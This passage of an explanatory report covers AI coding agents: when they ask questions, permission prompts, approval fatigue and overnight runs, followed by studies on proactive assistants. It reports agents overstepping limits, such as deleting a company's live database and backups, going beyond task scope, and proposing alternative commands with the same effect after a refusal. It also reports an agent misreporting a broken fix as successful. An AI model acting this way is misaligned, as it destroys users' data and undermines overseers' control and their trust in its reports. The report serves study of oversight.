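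An independent audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's best practice. Waymo (2025) announced the result in November 2025, before both the power cut and the wrong answer. McNamara also reports that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. Even if this company figure is right, it measures the safety of the whole service, not the effect of remote assistance.

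Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and he said he was working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted its own rules, which let emergency officials order driverless cars to clear an area and let police cite companies for traffic violations, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

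Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it does not apply to questions from the cars.

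## AI coding agents that ask, report or carry on

An AI coding agent combines a large language model with tools that let it read and change files, run commands and operate other software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in steps.

The car navigation system in the earlier example could not interpret "Why not my usual route?" A coding agent can answer the equivalent question about its code, and it can also ask, propose and object. Since the agent and the developer share a language, the remaining difficulty is judging when to speak. Needless questions distract the developer, but an agent that guesses instead of asking can delete a company's data by mistake.

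### A working session

In this invented session, a developer asks an agent to tidy up some databases.

| Message | Example | Who starts the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Delete the old test databases." | Developer |
| Clarifying question | "Four databases have 'test' in their names. Which ones are old?" | Agent |
| Request for permission | "Allow this command? It deletes test-2 and test-3." | Agent |
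| Progress report | "I've deleted test-2 and am removing the settings that refer to it." | Agent |
| Interruption | "Stop. The sales team still uses test-3." | Developer |

Clarifying questions and permission requests look similar on the screen but have different causes. The language model writes a clarifying question when it detects a gap in the instruction. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands, displays a permission request when the developer's settings require one. This can happen even when the instruction is clear, so a session may contain dozens of permission requests and no useful question.

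Real sessions go wrong in ways that have little to do with language. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them, includes an example in which a user asked for a change to a project's README, the text file that introduces it. The agent started installing software instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another example, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

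### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

The study also grouped the reasons for stopping. The table shows the five most common on each side.

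| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
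| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about a third of the interruptions, the user supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. An agent can ask only about gaps it detects, so being able to interrupt it remains useful even when it asks a lot of questions.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

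Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but it does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A beginner who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, while someone who has switched off approvals has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start from those who gave up.

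The company also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so complex work gets less step-by-step supervision even though the agent has more to ask about.

### What a company's study of its own product can show

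Anthropic can follow a whole session from the first instruction to the last interruption, which outsiders usually cannot do. But privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they used Claude to assess how complex each task was and why each side had stopped. They checked these assessments against data they could examine and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

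The larger limitation is that the study counts Claude Code's questions but doesn't measure whether they were worth asking. The agent may have asked about trivial choices and guessed at important ones. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often the agent stops to ask.

Based on the data, Anthropic also advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product that such rules would restrict, so its advice needs independent support, some of which comes from research on habitual approval.

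Outside researchers can study sessions that developers have made public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 20,574 of them from 1,639 code repositories. The sessions included the actual messages and covered more than one company's agent. However, developers who publish their logs may work differently from those who write confidential code.

### Assistants that speak first

Claude Code asks questions during a task that the user has already given it. Other researchers have tested assistants that offer help before the programmer asks. In *Need Help?*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), 65 students each programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made unprompted suggestions.

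The assistant made a suggestion once the student had been idle for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat message. If the student ran code that produced an error, the assistant offered help immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could expand. Chen and colleagues compared three versions, one of which made more suggestions at shorter intervals.

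| Version | Increase in sub-tasks completed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions, with a preview of the changed code | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

Students in the last group called the assistant "distracting" and "annoying", although they too completed more work than with ordinary chat. This version shortened the interval from 20 seconds to five, but it also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and lacked some of the instructions that guided their content. The drop in preference is therefore good evidence against this version as a whole, but it does not show that 20 seconds is the right interval.

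The productivity gain is also hard to attribute to initiative, because only the assistant that made suggestions could see the student's code. One student called ordinary chat "pretty useless" because it could not. An assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have produced much of the same gain.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by using the same language model and instructions in all three versions of its assistant, Codellaborator. Eighteen students used the versions and rated their disruption on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that only answered was rated 1.6, the one that also started exchanges 4.6, and the one that started exchanges and showed where it was working with a moving cursor 3.8. The visible cursor may have reduced disruption, but the difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant.

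When the assistant could start exchanges, students took about 19 or 20 seconds to understand and deal with each of its responses, instead of 35. But they did not finish their tasks any sooner. Many of the unprompted messages only acknowledged that the student had completed a piece of code, so some of the time saved per message may be because there was little to read.

Of 398 exchanges the assistant started, students took up 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They were most receptive after pasting in several lines of code, writing a comment or running the program. The assistant also started exchanges after 30 seconds of inactivity. Students said they were usually thinking during these pauses, though the researchers had assumed they had little to do. When they were stuck, students preferred to ask for help themselves.

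Pu and colleagues report that the largest share of disruptions, 33%, came while students were writing new code. That stage also accounted for 38% of all exchanges, so it was not unusually disruptive. The result is clearer for debugging, which accounted for 26% of exchanges but only 7% of disruptions. A programmer who has just seen an error message has stopped to look for the cause and welcomes help finding it.

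### Five days of ordinary work

Programming exercises last less than an hour, and the novelty of an assistant may not have worn off by the end. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who used a similar assistant in their own projects for five days in 2025. Some of the researchers work for JetBrains, which makes the programming software used in the study.

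The assistant offered to review the code each time a developer made a commit (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history). Developers took up 52% of these 155 offers. The assistant also offered help after a developer rejected an AI edit, and developers dismissed 62% of those 39 offers. One developer said the offers felt "like advertisement".

This fits the students' preference for help after running a program, since a commit also marks the end of a piece of work. But the offers differed in content as well as timing. A developer who has just rejected the AI's edit has a reason to doubt its next suggestion, whenever it comes. To separate the effect of timing from that of content, researchers would have to offer the same review at different times.

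The developers were less enthusiastic about the suggestions. Only 27% rated them as reliable, and one developer complained that the assistant summarised a commit and presented the summary as suggestions. Use of the assistant fell from 18 computers on the first day to eight on the fifth. People accepted its offers at a steady rate, but this may be partly because those who disliked them had left.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 106 papers to recommend, as a general rule, that agents respond by default and rarely interrupt people for anything that isn't urgent. The programming studies support this for suggestions about tidier code, which can wait for the next commit. But a warning that the commit contains a password needs to come immediately, because the password may be public by the next commit.

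### Whether agents notice what an instruction leaves out

An agent in the middle of a task faces a harder choice than an assistant with a suggestion, because staying silent means guessing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction. Some stated exactly what to do and to which object, while others referred vaguely to "the old one" when several objects matched. In half of the versions, a mistake would affect other people and be impossible to undo.

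The agents ran with approvals switched off, so only their own questions would have interrupted them. The table shows each outcome as a share of all runs. In the remaining runs, the agents mostly refused or stopped after making a plan.

| Harness and model | Did what was intended and no more | Changed the wrong thing or too much | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% |
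| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% |

DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked. It completed the most tasks but also made the most mistakes. When the agents acted, they made a mistake in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the harness and model.

Asking more did not always prevent mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its own company's harness as in OpenCode, but made mistakes in about the same share of runs. The extra questions mainly replaced correct actions and plans that the agent did not carry out. In practice, a user would have answered some of those questions and the agent could then have finished the task, but the test's scoring did not count this.

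The agents responded much more to uncertainty than to the severity of a possible mistake. They asked more often as the object became less clear, but they still acted in about 60% of runs with the vaguest descriptions. Only 9% of those actions were correct, compared with 68% when the instruction identified the object uniquely. They acted almost as often when a mistake would be widespread and irreversible (64%) as when it would be contained (66%). Under the rule for when an agent should ask, they should have been more willing to stop when a mistake would be more severe.

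Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has a specific question to ask when an object is unclear, but no missing fact to ask about when an action is dangerous. This may explain the models' behaviour, but it doesn't justify it, because a user can still answer a question such as "This will delete the live database and its backups. Shall I continue?"

These results come from small or inexpensive models, not the strongest ones of late 2026, and newer models may do better. The test accepts only one correct action per task, which may be too strict in a few cases. When agents acted on a clearly identified object, they still made mistakes in about a third of runs, so better questions about the object would not have prevented every mistake.

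Other benchmarks supply answers to the agent's questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five important facts in each task. The agent can recover a fact by asking a simulated person, but only if the question is directly about that fact, so asking "Any other requirements?" does not work.

ClarifyCodeBench also tests for unnecessary questions. It mixes 419 incomplete programming tasks with 80 complete ones and allows up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, so asking about a complete task lowers it. *CONTRA* (2026) used the benchmark to evaluate agents built on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

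### Approval before an irreversible step

Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case that caused real harm. An agent was reportedly working on a test version of software belonging to the company PocketOS. Its instructions did not restrict it to the test version, and it deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

A harness can ask for approval even when the model would have carried on. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve an action once or grant wider permission for a session or longer. Claude Code also has an Auto Mode, which Anthropic introduced partly because users were tiring of approval requests.

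If people must approve every action, an agent has to ask before editing a code comment just as it does before deleting a database. Approval should instead depend on how severe the consequences could be. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only about those would leave people far fewer requests to read, although a million actions would still include about 8,000 irreversible ones.

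Those actions are hard to recognise in advance. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents went beyond the intended scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned a single file or similar object. When it concerned settings that many services share, such as those that direct traffic or control alerts, they did so in 60% and 77% of runs. A one-line change to a shared setting may look harmless but affect every customer. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a person involved for shared systems. They also want the operating system to block dangerous commands unless someone outside the agent confirms them, which would work even if the model and the harness both failed.

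Permission to use a tool is also different from permission to do a particular job. Restricting an agent to certain folders doesn't limit how much it does in them. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that agents had done more than they were asked to do, even though they stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a developer refuses a request. This is useful if the developer objected only to the method. But if they objected to the outcome, such as deleting a database, the agent may propose a different command with the same effect. Developers should therefore be able to say, when they refuse a request, whether they object to the method or the outcome.

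### Approval by habit

Users may check each request less carefully when a harness asks more often. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless and users still reject about 7%.

Habit is likely part of the explanation. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study of 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

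*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to software projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They might have correctly learned that the agents' code was usually good. To rule that out, researchers would have to check whether the later approvals let through more faults.

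Some approval requests are hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined on agents and files. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The request would be more useful if it listed the files the script would change or delete.

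Showing developers fewer requests would also help, provided the harness still shows them the harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, one of them harmful, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take 50 minutes, which few people will spend. If the harness approves 190 automatically, reading the other ten takes two and a half minutes, but the developer can catch the harmful request only if it is among those ten.

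A developer can also agree limits in advance, much like the working agreements in NASA's research. Conleash, the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, attaches a boundary to every "Always Allow". A developer could, for example, let an agent delete anything in a temporary folder but nothing elsewhere. In the ordinary interface that the researchers used for comparison, clicking "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

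### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Most exchanges with a coding agent involve little time pressure. In Anthropic's study, half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the developer was probably still nearby when the agent stopped. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes about three months earlier. These figures measure how long the agent worked, not how long it waited for a reply.

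Waiting becomes the main problem when a developer leaves an agent to work overnight. If the agent stops with a question at 6:10 p.m. and nobody returns until 9 a.m., it loses almost 15 hours waiting for an answer that may take ten seconds to type. The first version of Friday in Electric Elves also waited indefinitely for an absent user.

The agent could avoid some of these delays by asking earlier, but the best moment depends on the question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helped at different points in a long task. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. Information about the inputs, such as which data to use, remained useful until about halfway. After the halfway point, asking for either kind of information produced worse results than never asking.

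If the work in an eight-hour run is spread evenly, 10% is 48 minutes. The agent should therefore read through the project and ask its questions about the goal before the developer goes home. In the same conversation, the developer can set limits for the night, such as leaving the live database alone, and should enforce them with access restrictions rather than rely on the agent's judgement.

Some questions will still come up while the developer is asleep. If the next step is easy to undo, such as an edit to a separate copy of the code, the agent should choose the most likely interpretation, record it and continue. If the step can't be undone, the agent should leave it for approval and work on something that doesn't depend on it. Its morning report should begin with its guesses and the steps awaiting approval, because a developer who has to search through eight hours of activity for them may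 miss a wrong guess.
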